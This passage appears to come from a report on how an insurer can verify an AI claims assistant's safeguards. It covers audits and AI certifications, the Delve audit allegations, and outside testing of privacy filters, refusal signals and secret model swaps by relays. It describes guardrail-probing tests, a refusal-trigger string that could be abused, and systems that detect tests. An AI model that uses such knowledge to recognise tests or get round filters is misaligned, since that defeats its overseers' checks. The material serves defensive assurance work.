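The draft contract in the first section covers 2027, and the vendor's report for that year will use the old criteria unless the vendor adopts the new ones early. If the first examination under the mandatory criteria covers 2028, the insurer will probably read the results in early 2029.

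### Additions for AI systems

Vendors don't have to wait for the AICPA. Several organisations already offer AI-specific checks, which differ mainly in whether anyone tries out the system.

| Scheme | Subject | Does the assessor test behaviour or documents? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Controls Matrix | A company's AI-specific controls | Mostly documents, including reports of other people's tests |
| STAR for AI | Assessments that a company publishes in a registry | Depends on the assessment |
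| ISO/IEC 42001 | The way a company manages AI | Documents, records and interviews |
| AIUC-1 | One or more AI agents | Both |

The AI Controls Matrix comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud services. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) sets out what an auditor should do for each control. For output filters, the auditor verifies that the company has defined processes and technical measures, that it has clear documentation, and that somebody regularly red-teams the system, meaning they attack it to find its weaknesses. The auditor then reads the red team's findings and checks that the company acted on them.

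This improves on the Trust Services Criteria because the auditor has to look for an output filter by name. But a screenshot and a red-team report might satisfy most of the steps. To verify that measures "are in place", one auditor could send the assistant test messages, while another could reasonably decide that the documents were enough. The guidelines also cover agents' authorised actions, which should lead the auditor to ask whether the assistant has permission to make payments at all. Another step is to obtain the company's existing assurance reports, such as SOC 2, and check whether AI risks were in scope, which the insurer could also do right away.

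STAR for AI is the Alliance's related assurance programme, and its registry lists the standards each company has been assessed against. Anyone can read the registry, which is a clear advantage over a confidential SOC 2 report. However, entries range from a company's own answers to a questionnaire to assessments by outside auditors, so the insurer should check which kind an entry is before giving it any weight.

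ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. Unlike SOC 2, it leads to a certificate. Outside bodies accredit the certifiers, and the accounting firm Sensiba reports that the American accreditor ANAB approved the first certifier in September 2024. An auditor would check that the vendor had assessed the risks of its claims assistant, made somebody responsible for them and followed its own procedures. A company that does these things is probably more likely to notice a broken filter. But the certificate covers the management system, so the auditor can award it without sending the assistant a message.

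### AIUC-1 and the AICPA's joint offering

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Of the schemes in the table, it tests behaviour most directly. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the client's policies and safeguards and help close them. They then test the agent in production for problems such as data leakage and unsafe tool calls, and an outside auditor reviews the evidence. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

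Data leakage and unsafe tool calls are close to what the insurer worries about. If AIUC's testers tried and failed to get another customer's claim details out of the assistant, the insurer would learn more than it could from any settings page. It still wouldn't know whether the filter or the model's training had stopped them, or whether the filter ran every day between the four rounds of testing each year.

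Zeltser points out other limits in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. The vendor could submit a simple help-desk agent and leave out the one that pays claims. Documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls. The certificate also reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest.

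AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents failed. That is a fair point about failures that lead to claims on AIUC's insurance, but it is weaker for a privacy leak that nobody notices.

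AIUC also helps companies close their gaps before it tests them. Schellman's chief executive argues that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls (Desai, 2026). He was writing about evaluators in general, but the concern seems to apply to AIUC. The outside auditors provide some protection, although they don't run the technical tests. Schellman was the first of these auditors, so it has a commercial interest in the scheme. Sensiba (2026) announced its own full accreditation on November 4.

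In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering, which Desai describes as a SOC 2 examination paired with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly retests. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

The two parts could complement each other. The accountant can examine a year of payment approvals and find out who could change the filter, while AIUC's testers try to make the assistant misbehave. But the insurer should check that both parts cover the same system. A SOC 2 examination of the claims platform and an AIUC-1 certificate for the help-desk agent would both leave out the claims assistant.

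### Reading the report

The insurer can find most of these gaps in an hour or two if it knows where to look:

1. Search management's description for the assistant, the model and each route. If the assistant isn't there, the rest of the report says little about it.
2. Check the type, the categories and the dates. A Type 2 report for 2026 contains no evidence about March 2027. Vendors often cover the months since with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed. No accountant has examined that statement.
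3. Find the line for each promise in the list of tests and look at the verb. "Inquired" on its own is weak. "Inspected the configuration" usually means that somebody looked at the settings on one day.
4. Read every exception, and treat management's reply to it as the company's own account.
5. Read the lists of carved-out subcontractors and customer controls, and make sure that somebody is responsible for each item.

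Vague wording anywhere in a SOC 2 report is a warning sign. EY's *AI vulnerability discovery is reshaping SOC reporting* gives the example "vulnerabilities are tracked, prioritized and remediated based on risk" and suggests that such phrases may no longer be enough. "AI outputs are monitored as appropriate" would be just as hard to test. Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, suggests in the Journal of Accountancy that readers consider whether the report fits the system and whether the tests suit the controls. These checks assume that the auditor carried out the tests described in the report, which a poor auditor may not have done.

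If the promises are missing, the insurer can ask the vendor to add them before the next examination. The vendor's management writes the list of controls, so it can include a line such as "the payment service rejects any payment above $5,000 from the assistant that has no recorded approval". The accountant would then have to test that control, and the insurer would see the result. A small customer may not have enough influence to get this, but an insurer about to renew a large contract probably does.

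## When can a clean audit report be relied on?

In March 2026, an anonymous author alleged that hundreds of software companies had clean SOC 2 reports even though no accountant had actually carried out the tests. The start-up that arranged the reports denies the allegation.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 examinations by gathering evidence and producing a draft report. An outside accounting firm issues the final report. Two students left MIT in 2023 to build the company, which soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

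In December 2025, several hundred Delve customers received an email saying that a spreadsheet with links to their draft reports was public and that the reports were fraudulent. One customer investigated with several others and, under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the accounting firms signed them without real checks.

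The leaked files included 494 SOC 2 reports, mostly drafts. DeepDelver searched them for a sentence about software that scans devices and found it in 493. Two other clumsy phrases appeared about as often. The matches are good evidence of a common template, though they don't show that whole reports were identical. They aren't good evidence of fraud, since small companies that use the same cloud services may well have the same controls and describe them in the same words.

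The test results are harder to explain, because DeepDelver found the same ones in all 259 of the Type 2 reports, which cover a period of months. According to each one, the accountant could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left. Even if each company independently had a generous 95% chance of keeping all its customers for the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 600,000. All 259 reports also listed cyber insurance as a control but gave a result about a lack of cyber incidents instead, with the same word missing from the sentence.

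Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had supplied its signature, network diagram or description of itself. One draft, probably a trial run, included an auditor's report on a company called "g". DeepDelver infers that Delve wrote the conclusions before any auditor saw evidence. The blanks show only that the conclusions came before the client's description, and other evidence may already have been on the platform. Even so, an accountant can't properly conclude that a description is fair before it exists.

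DeepDelver also says that Delve's platform gave their own company a public "trust" page listing security measures before anybody had done any work, and that the company never implemented more than half of them. The page listed a penetration test (a commissioned attempt to break in) and rehearsals for restoring lost data, but according to DeepDelver neither took place. This may be the most important allegation for a customer, because it is about the controls as well as the paperwork. DeepDelver compared experiences with people at other Delve clients and reports the same patterns in all their accounts, but doesn't name them.

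Delve published a denial on March 20, Inc. reported. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve says that it gives customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. It argues that overlap is normal when clients adopt a standard set of controls, and that its ready-made board minutes and policies are starting points, not fake evidence.

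This answer is fair for the controls but weak for the results. A template can supply the sentence "we delete a customer's data when the customer leaves", but it can't establish that no customer left. Delve could still be right if the auditors did their tests and then replaced the prewritten results. DeepDelver gives two examples of clients whose final reports matched the drafts except for the auditor's signature, and claims that the other reports matched too. The auditors' working papers, which record who tested what and when, could settle the question, but nobody appears to have published them.

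Delve's next statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, was more apologetic. Kaushik, the chief executive, conceded that the company had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering every active customer a free re-audit, and halting any automation that interacted with auditors' work. Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought the service under false pretences, stolen the data and used it in a smear campaign. Even if that is true, it doesn't change the contents of the files, and Kaushik refers to the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's own. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory.

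None of this establishes fraud. No court, regulator or licensing board appears to have published a finding against Delve or its auditors, and a general admission of falling short doesn't confirm any particular allegation.

The allegations don't show that Delve's customers lack controls. Scape, a software company and Delve customer, wrote in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls "exist and operate independently of Delve", which may well be true. Learning that a report is worthless removes evidence that the controls work without showing that they are missing. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, argues that the case reveals a gap between a vendor's documents and what happens inside the vendor. The leaked drafts can't show how wide that gap is, because they contain little first-hand information about the companies.

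### Why five reports show more than one

Accountants were worried about such reports before DeepDelver's post. In February 2026, members of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group warned in the Journal of Accountancy about software vendors that promise a report in weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors, which number in the dozens, are not accounting firms and cannot sign a report, so some have built networks of firms, often small ones, that can. One member of the group, Terry O'Brien, complained that any five reports from such a network are the same apart from the client's logo. O'Brien works for Schellman, which competes with the cheap providers, and the other accountants quoted have a similar interest in discouraging clients from using them.

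In May, the AICPA changed its advice to peer reviewers, the outside accountants who periodically examine a selection of a firm's work as part of the profession's own quality checks. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal the new problems. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable or other warning signs appear, the reviewer may now pick several files, often about five, from different partners. The reviewer compares the reports with each other and with earlier years' reports.

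Suppose a reviewer opens the file on the insurer's vendor. The accountant assessed ten risks, sampled 25 payments and found no exceptions, which looks plausible. The reviewer then opens the files on a payroll processor, a dating app, a maker of hospital software and a start-up with four employees. They contain the same ten risks, samples of 25 and identical results, including 25 employee background checks at the start-up. The reviewer had to read these other files to see that nobody had designed the first client's tests for that client. Choosing files from different partners helps show whether the whole firm works this way or just one person.

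Some similarity is innocent, so it matters which parts match.

| Part of the examination | Would it normally match across clients? |
| --- | --- |
| Wording of the opinion | Yes, because professional standards supply much of it |
| List of controls | Often, if the clients started from the same template |
| Description of the system | No, apart from stock phrases |
| Risks and sample sizes | Sometimes, but not for very different companies |
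| Test results | Only routine ones, such as "no exceptions noted" |

If the files show that the firm did not follow professional standards, the reviewer calls the examinations "nonconforming". The firm may then have to change its quality procedures or have an outsider review its completed work. AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early in the process, starting June 1.

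Comparing reports for identical sentences can expose copying, but it won't catch a firm that invents different results for each client. A language model can now reword a report for pennies, so identical sentences may soon disappear even from reports with no real tests behind them. Reviewers will then have to rely more on the working papers, for instance by checking whether the accountant has the original list of payments and when they received it.

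### Who pays the auditor

The vendor of the insurer's claims assistant chooses the accountant, pays the fee and has a large say in what the examination covers. If the accountant finds that the approval gate let 40 payments through, the vendor can hire somebody else next year. The insurer relies on the result but has no contract with the accountant. An accountant who wants to keep the client therefore has a reason to look less closely, even if nobody asks for a favourable report.

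Software vendors like Delve can add to this pressure, because an accounting firm may depend on one of them for most of its clients. The AICPA's ethics staff addressed these relationships in April, in Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*. Their guidance lists arrangements that can threaten an accountant's independence:

- The software vendor sends the accountant a large share of its clients, or has an exclusive deal with it.
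- The software vendor sells the examination as part of a package and sets the accountant's fee.
- The software vendor sets a fixed deadline, whatever the accountant needs to test.
- The software vendor has a right to sit in on the accountant's discussions with the client.

The guidance also warns about contracts that forbid the two firms from disparaging each other, which could stop an accountant from telling a client that the software's evidence is poor. Accountants may not advertise a "100% pass rate", and they remain responsible if a software vendor does so on their behalf. An accountant who can't fix a serious conflict must turn down the work.

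Price competition makes thorough work harder. DeepDelver reports that Delve first asked for $15,000, then came down to $13,000. When Delve learned that the client was considering a competitor, it cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a penetration test. Someone at an audit firm later offered DeepDelver both audits for less than $2,000. At $100 an hour, that would pay for less than 20 hours of work for both audits combined.

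Customers contribute to the problem when they ask for a report and don't read it. DeepDelver says that quite a few large companies never looked at the reports they asked for. A vendor that sells to such customers gains nothing from a stricter auditor. Customers have a reason to take more care, because companies that relied on a flawed certification may bear the liability, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

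Accountants are paid by the clients they examine, but several things deter them from simply giving those clients the result they want. They need a licence, which a state board can revoke, and they face peer review. The AICPA's code also makes them answerable for false claims that others make on their behalf, and a firm with a reputation for worthless reports will lose clients whose customers read the reports. Most AI evaluators face fewer deterrents. Those on accountants are still limited, because a licensing board usually needs a complaint before it acts and few people outside the client ever see a SOC 2 report. Peer review is more promising now that reviewers compare files, although it is too early to know how many bad examinations this will catch.

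The software vendors reply that their tools make examinations cheaper and the evidence better. They have a point about the evidence. Hourly records from a tool connected to the privacy filter's settings would be far more informative than a screenshot that an employee took in March. The accountants who issued the February warning accept this benefit too. Delve claims that its own software has more than 120 automated integrations, but DeepDelver found that most were forms for uploading screenshots. Either way, software can collect the evidence while the accountant decides what to test and what the results mean.

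### Auditors of AI systems

AI audits have the same payment problem and fewer rules about who may do them. In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, large AI companies committed to outside assessment of their safeguards. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer that hired a friendly consultant for a week could claim to have kept the commitment, just like one that hired a large team with full access for six months.

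Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from stricter rules on who may perform them. That is a reason to be careful about the remedies, but the gap she describes is real if the accord leaves those terms undefined.

Her proposals include minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation, in which an outside body checks that a firm is competent and impartial. Competence is a particular problem for AI because the work needs both people who understand how models behave and people who can test a company's records. An experienced accountant might watch the claims assistant refuse to reveal a policy number and record that the filter works, without realising that the refusal came from the model. Accreditation would make such mistakes less likely, but an accredited firm can still do careless work for a particular client.

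Desai also wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and state what they left out. The most useful disclosures for the insurer would be the terms of the engagement: who chose the scope, who set the deadline, how much the vendor paid, and whether the vendor could edit the findings or end the contract early. Disclosing these terms would cost almost nothing, but it would help only customers who read them and are willing to reject a report because of them. Still, one large insurer that did so might be enough to change a vendor's behaviour.

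A more direct remedy is to change who pays the auditor. Several insurers that use the same claims assistant could share the cost of an audit and choose the auditor. They want to find faults because they would pay for the resulting losses. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every vendor and assign the auditors, so that no vendor could reward a lenient one. The vendor would still control access to its systems under either arrangement, and the second would probably need a new law. A simpler step is to appoint the auditor for a fixed term of, say, three years, during which the vendor can't dismiss it for finding problems.

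Someone also has to check the auditors' work. Desai calls for independent quality review, and financial auditing has a strong version of it. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. The board can censure or fine auditors and limit their right to audit these companies, according to NASBA, the association of state boards that license accountants. The SEC approves the board's rules and budget.

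In March 2025, the PCAOB (2025) announced that a single-partner firm had agreed to a $40,000 fine and the loss of its registration, and that the partner had agreed to be barred. The board found that the firm had not assessed risks properly or gathered enough evidence in two audits of one client. Critics of quick SOC 2 reports make much the same complaints, but the PCAOB doesn't oversee SOC 2 examinations, and no equivalent body oversees AI audits.

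An AI version of the board could keep a register of auditors, read their working papers without asking the vendor's permission, and repeat some of their tests. Repeating a test would be harder than in accounting, where last year's invoices still exist, because the vendor may have replaced the model and filter since the audit. The board would have to do some of its checks during the audit, and it would have to compete with AI companies for people who could do them. Such a body could take years to set up, so customers will have to do some of the checking themselves for now.

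### Signs a reader can check

The insurer can learn a good deal about the accounting firm before opening the report:

- Does the firm have a licence? NASBA's CPAverify database covers most American accountants and firms. The insurer should also phone the firm, using a number from the licensing record, and ask whether it issued this report.
- What did its last peer review find, and did the reviewer look at any SOC 2 work?
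- Could it have done the work? A firm with ten examiners who each work 1,800 hours a year has 18,000 hours. If it signs 1,000 reports, it can spend 18 hours on each, including the writing.
- Who introduced it to the vendor, and who set the fee and the deadline? A small firm or one with staff abroad may be perfectly good, but a firm that gets nearly all its clients from one software vendor will find it hard to say no to that vendor.

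The most revealing check of the report itself is often to compare it with facts the insurer already knows. If the vendor told its customers about a security incident in May, but the accountant reported that the incident procedure could not be tested because there were no incidents, something is wrong. Something is also wrong if a test result has nothing to do with its control, like the one about cyber insurance. The insurer should also check that the report contains tests for every category the vendor claims. DeepDelver found one company whose description claimed all five SOC 2 categories although the auditor had tested only Security.

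The report's dates can also help a reader judge whether to rely on it. If a Type 2 period ended on a Friday and the accountant signed the report the following Monday, the accountant would have had only a weekend to examine evidence from the last weeks of the period.

A large insurer probably has SOC 2 reports from dozens of suppliers. It can sort them by accounting firm and make the same comparison as the peer reviewers, starting with the test results. If the results match too closely, or if the contract is important enough, IANS suggests checking five to ten controls against the underlying evidence. For example, the insurer might ask for the approval record behind one $7,200 payment. The vendor should be able to produce it within a day if the gate works as promised.

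## How can an outsider tell whether a guardrail is running?

The insurer can also test its privacy filter without an accountant by asking the assistant for information the filter should withhold. If the assistant provides it, the filter has failed at least once on that route. If it doesn't, the insurer still has to work out whether the filter or something else blocked the information.

### What penetration testers do

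Before a penetration test, the company and the testers it hires to break in agree on which systems, accounts and dates are in scope. They also agree on rules, such as which data the testers must leave alone and whom to call if something breaks, and on how much to tell the testers beforehand. In a black-box test, the testers start with what any outsider has. In a white-box test, they also get source code, settings and design documents. Black-box tests are more realistic, but white-box tests usually find more faults in the same time.

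For each finding, the report gives steps exact enough for the company's engineers to reproduce it. After the repair, the testers repeat those steps. When they retest a filter, they should also use new examples, because an engineer can make the original test pass by blocking only the message it used.

Banks in the EU go further and allow test attacks on the systems their customers are using. The European Central Bank (ECB) first published its method in 2018. The current version, *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), has preparation, testing and closure phases. During testing, specialists study who might plausibly attack the bank and how, and a red team then acts out those scenarios on live systems. Only a small control team at the bank knows about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to real intruders. Under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, significant banks must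 undergo such a test at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

TIBER-EU shows that a test can be both authorised and a surprise, as the insurer needs. But the insurer only wants to know whether the filter is there, which is a more modest aim than finding out whether an expert could defeat it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recently reported that skilled testers can still get past the safeguards they examine, although this now takes far more effort on some models.

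### Harmless test cases

Since the 1990s, antivirus users have been able to test their software with the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus programs are supposed to react to as they would to a virus. Two groups of antivirus researchers developed it so that nobody would need real malware to run a test, according to EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile*. A company can also use the file to check that virus alerts reach its central logging system, as Stevens (2015) notes in *The EICAR Test File*.

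According to AMTSO's *Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti Malware Testing* (2018), a paper from an industry standards group, the file is meant to show whether antivirus software is installed "correctly" and what happens when the software finds a virus. The file can't measure how many real viruses the software catches, because every antivirus company knows about it.

AI systems have no common equivalent. The closest was a fixed string, published in an earlier version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, that made the company's models return a refusal so that developers could check how their applications handled it. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* warned that anyone who could get the string into a model's input could stop the model from answering, and reports that the string no longer worked as of May 2026. The string was a better test of the application than of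 the classifier, which might have recognised it and missed everything else.

Testers therefore have to write their own cases. Each request should be one that the model would normally answer, that the stated policy clearly forbids, and that would harm nobody if answered. For example, Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a training exercise on a personal website, adds a guardrail against financial advice to an application on Amazon's Bedrock service. A script sends a question about what Amazon Bedrock is and gets an ordinary answer. It then sends "should I put my savings into Tesla stock?" and gets the guardrail's blocked message. Most models would give some answer to that question, so the block probably didn't come from the model.

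A request for something dangerous would be a worse test, because the model would probably refuse it with or without a filter. If the model and the filter both failed, the tester would receive the dangerous answer.

### A test of the insurer's privacy filter

If the insurer's tester asks for another customer's address, the model itself will probably decline, so the test has to give the model an innocent reason to include the address.

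The insurer controls its own customer records, so it can create two fictitious policyholders, Otto Renwick and Mabel Thornquist. The notes on Renwick's claim for a flooded kitchen record that the loss adjuster also visited a neighbour, Mabel Thornquist of 14 Alder Road, on the same day. Thornquist isn't a party to the claim. The tester logs in as Renwick and asks the assistant to summarise the notes, including everyone the adjuster visited. A helpful model would give Thornquist's name and address, and the filter described in the contract must withhold that reply.

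The tester then repeats the request from another made-up account. The claim notes are the same, except that the neighbour is Ruth Calloway of 9 Alder Road, who isn't in the customer database. The model receives two almost identical requests, but a filter that compares its replies with the customer list should treat the two replies differently.

| Reply about Thornquist (a customer) | Reply about Calloway (not a customer) | Most likely explanation |
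| --- | --- | --- |
| Withheld | Complete | A filter that checks the customer list ran on this route |
| Withheld | Withheld | A filter blocks any name with an address, or the model declined both times |
| Complete | Complete | The filter is missing on this route, or it missed this case |
| Complete except for her details | Complete | A check removed her details, perhaps before the model saw them |
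| Complete except for her details | Complete except for her details | The model left them out, or a check removes all such details |

The last result is a common problem. The tester can reword the question until the assistant reliably includes Calloway's details, and only then use the same wording for Thornquist. Calloway's case also keeps the tester from mistaking a broken assistant that withholds everything for one with an excellent filter.

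The tester should send both requests by every route (the website, the phone app and the programming interface used by the call centre), because a filter may work on one route and fail on another. In *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, Klymok (December 2025) reported setting a model's content filter to block, only for an agent using that model to answer messages from every category the filter was supposed to catch. A Microsoft moderator replied that the fault was probably in the platform and that the filter triggered in the "Try it out" interface but not when an agent called the same model, so a test in that interface alone would have missed the fault.

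Two applications can also have different filters on the same route. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* explains that, in an older version of Foundry, an application can name a filter configuration in an individual request, which overrides the one attached to the model. The same guide lists the filter for personal information as a preview feature that is off by default. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that it uses Microsoft's content filters even if nothing in its application checks for personal information such as addresses.

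To keep the system from detecting the test, as Volkswagen's cars did, the test accounts should have ordinary email addresses and a few routine questions about premiums in their history. The insurer should also vary when it sends requests. It might send some on a weekend night, some just after the vendor releases an update, and some in the busiest hour after a storm, when an overloaded filter is most likely to let replies through.

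For every request, the tester records the time, route, account, exact wording and full response, including the technical fields. Without these records, the vendor can't reproduce a failure and may reasonably dispute it. One leaked address shows that the filter isn't perfect, but a run of successes is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on the number of tests, which the next section covers.

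### Interpreting a blocked reply

Technical fields in the system's response often give the quickest answer. On Bedrock, a response from a model with a guardrail includes a field that reads "INTERVENED" or "NONE", according to *Test your guardrail* in Amazon's AWS documentation. The customer can also request a trace that shows the guardrail's assessments.

"INTERVENED" is useful when the insurer calls Bedrock directly. If the call goes through the vendor's software, the vendor can remove such fields or write its own, so they are only as reliable as the vendor. The insurer should check them against what happened to Thornquist's address.

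Even an honest provider's response format can leave it unclear whether a classifier or the model itself refused a request. Anthropic's billing guide gives both kinds of refusal the same stop reason, but the current version of *Handle streaming refusals* lists the model's own refusals as ordinary text. The category field doesn't always settle the matter, because Anthropic leaves it empty when a classifier's refusal fits none of the named categories. A tester should first send a few requests with known outcomes to see how each kind of refusal looks on that version of the service. A customer who monitors only error rates would miss Anthropic's classifier refusals, because they aren't errors.

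The wording of the reply is weaker evidence, with a partial exception for filters that mask personal data instead of blocking the whole reply. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives {NAME} and {EMAIL} as examples of tags that replace the original text. If the assistant writes that the adjuster also visited "{NAME}", a filter has very likely edited the reply, since models seldom write that way unless a prompt tells them to.

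If the vendor allows it, comparing replies with the filter on and off gives much better evidence. The tester sends the same request 20 times with the filter on and 20 times with it off, using the same model and instructions. If Thornquist's address appears in 19 of the replies without the filter and in none of those with it, the filter is keeping the address out. If the address appears in neither set, the model is probably withholding it, and the test doesn't show whether the filter works. The vendor can run this comparison in a copy of the system, but the tester must then confirm that the live system behaves like the copy.

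Bedrock's detect mode, which resembles Foundry's annotate setting, lets a customer see what the guardrail would have caught without switching it off. A vendor could leave the guardrail in this mode by mistake, and its records would show many detections even though every reply had gone out. Customers need approval to turn off blocking or only annotate with Microsoft's filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm.

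Response times can suggest that a guardrail is running but can't confirm it, because a block can make a response faster or slower. An input filter may stop the request before the model starts and so answer faster than the model would have. But if a developer using Anthropic's service has asked for automatic fallback, a request that a classifier declines goes to another model, and the wait for the first word includes the declined attempt. Server load and answer length also affect response times. A consistent difference over many matched requests suggests an extra step, but it doesn't show what the step is.

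Fallback can also spoil a series of tests. After one request in a conversation has gone to the other model, Anthropic may send later requests in that conversation directly to that model for about an hour. A tester who sends ten messages in that conversation could therefore test the intended model only once. Each test should begin a new conversation.

*Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) addresses the harder problem of whether an outsider can identify which guardrail an agent uses. It defines separate tests for the input and output sides that also aim to recognise customised versions of a known guardrail. Such a method could help if a vendor names the product it uses, but it would be less useful for a privacy filter that the vendor wrote itself.

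Test results also go out of date. In *Content filter severity downgrade*, a question to Azure's support team, a customer reported that the filter now gave lower severity ratings to some inputs it had previously blocked. The customer couldn't tell whether the filter had become more accurate or less sensitive. The insurer would have the same doubt if its old test messages started getting through, but it would at least know when the change happened.

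### Has someone swapped the model?

The model behind the assistant can change, as well as the filter. A vendor's safety tests usually cover a named model, and a cheaper substitute may not refuse the same requests. Many companies also buy access through resellers, known as relays, which are supposed to forward requests to the model the customer chose but could secretly use another.

In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues investigated unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers, then tested 24 endpoints (model connections) at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with the typical answers of known models, and another three differed substantially from the official versions. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through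 Google and about 37% through the resellers. Scores for harmful output ranged from below the official figure to nearly twice as high, so a customer who relied on the official model's safety record could have been misled. Zhang and colleagues note that a fingerprint can't prove which model answered or that the reseller meant to deceive. They tested popular services in a market where most operators hide their identities, so the failure rate is weak evidence about mainstream suppliers.

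Smaller changes are much harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several detection methods on quantised models, which are compressed copies that cost less to run.

| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Train a classifier on 10,000 text samples per model version | About 50% accuracy, the same as guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | It may name its family, but under 5% of answers about its size or compression were right |
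| Give it a standard exam | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its compressed copy 77.8% |
| Compare samples of its text statistically with the real model's | No better than chance once the copy wrote only 20% of the answers |

Cai and colleagues had more success with log probabilities, the model's figures for how likely each word was, but many providers don't release these. They concluded that no software method could reliably expose a provider determined to deceive on every service, and suggested hardware-based proof instead, which a later section covers.

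Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive, at least when the provider swaps the whole model. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, chosen because the official model answers them consistently. In tests on 16 endpoints, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved the provider money and raised no false alarms in the 16 control cases where the model had not been swapped.

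Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use even simpler questions, which ask a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Each model consistently picks some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The tester asks the official service five such questions 1,000 times each and stores the answers, then asks the relay each question 50 times.

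Suppose, to simplify, that one question has two possible answers. The official model picks "7" in 600 of 1,000 replies, and the relay picks it in 15 of 50. If the two were the same model, the best estimate of its preference for "7" would be 615 out of 1,050, or 58.6%, and the relay should have picked it about 29 times. The chi-squared statistic adds up these gaps between observed counts (O) and expected counts (E):

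χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E ≈ 17.7

A gap this large would arise by chance about once in 40,000 tries, which is the question's p-value. The method then combines the p-values from all five questions:

T = ⅕ Σ tan[π(½ − p)], and the overall p-value = ½ − arctan(T)/π

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to T, while a very small one adds a huge amount, so one question that shows a difference can make the overall result significant even if the other four show none. The method treats any p-value below 0.0001 as 0.0001. If one question has that p-value and the other four have p-values of 0.5, the overall p-value is about 0.0005, well below the usual threshold of 0.05.

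Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another, running 1,000 audits of each. Most replacements produced average p-values between 0.001 and 0.0001. For the four models whose costs they studied, an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and was right more than 99.5% of the time. At a threshold of 0.05, roughly one audit in 20 of an honest relay will still fail. An insurer testing daily should expect one or two false alarms a month, and should repeat a failed audit before accusing anyone.

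A mismatch doesn't prove that the model was swapped, because Miao and colleagues found that, for some models, even minor changes to the settings made the same model fail the audit. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this problem for providers that swap the model in only some requests. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the answers a little, whereas occasional swaps produce individual answers that look very unusual for the advertised model. A relay might also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model, so the insurer can't rule out substitution on its ordinary traffic.

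These tests work better on a direct connection to a model than on a finished product such as the insurer's claims assistant, which has its own instructions and tools and no official copy to compare it with. The vendor could easily test its model supplier, though, and the insurer could ask for the results. Without an official copy, a tester can compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does this with prompts whose answers change greatly after even a tiny change to the model. Its method needs only the text of the replies and costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method. A detected change may be a harmless update, but it is a good reason to rerun the Thornquist test.

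Switching models can be part of a safeguard. When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, a less capable model may answer instead, and the response includes the name of the model that answered. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, the institute's testing tool, records this name for each answer. A tester who ignored the name could credit the wrong model with a safe reply.

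### Permission to test

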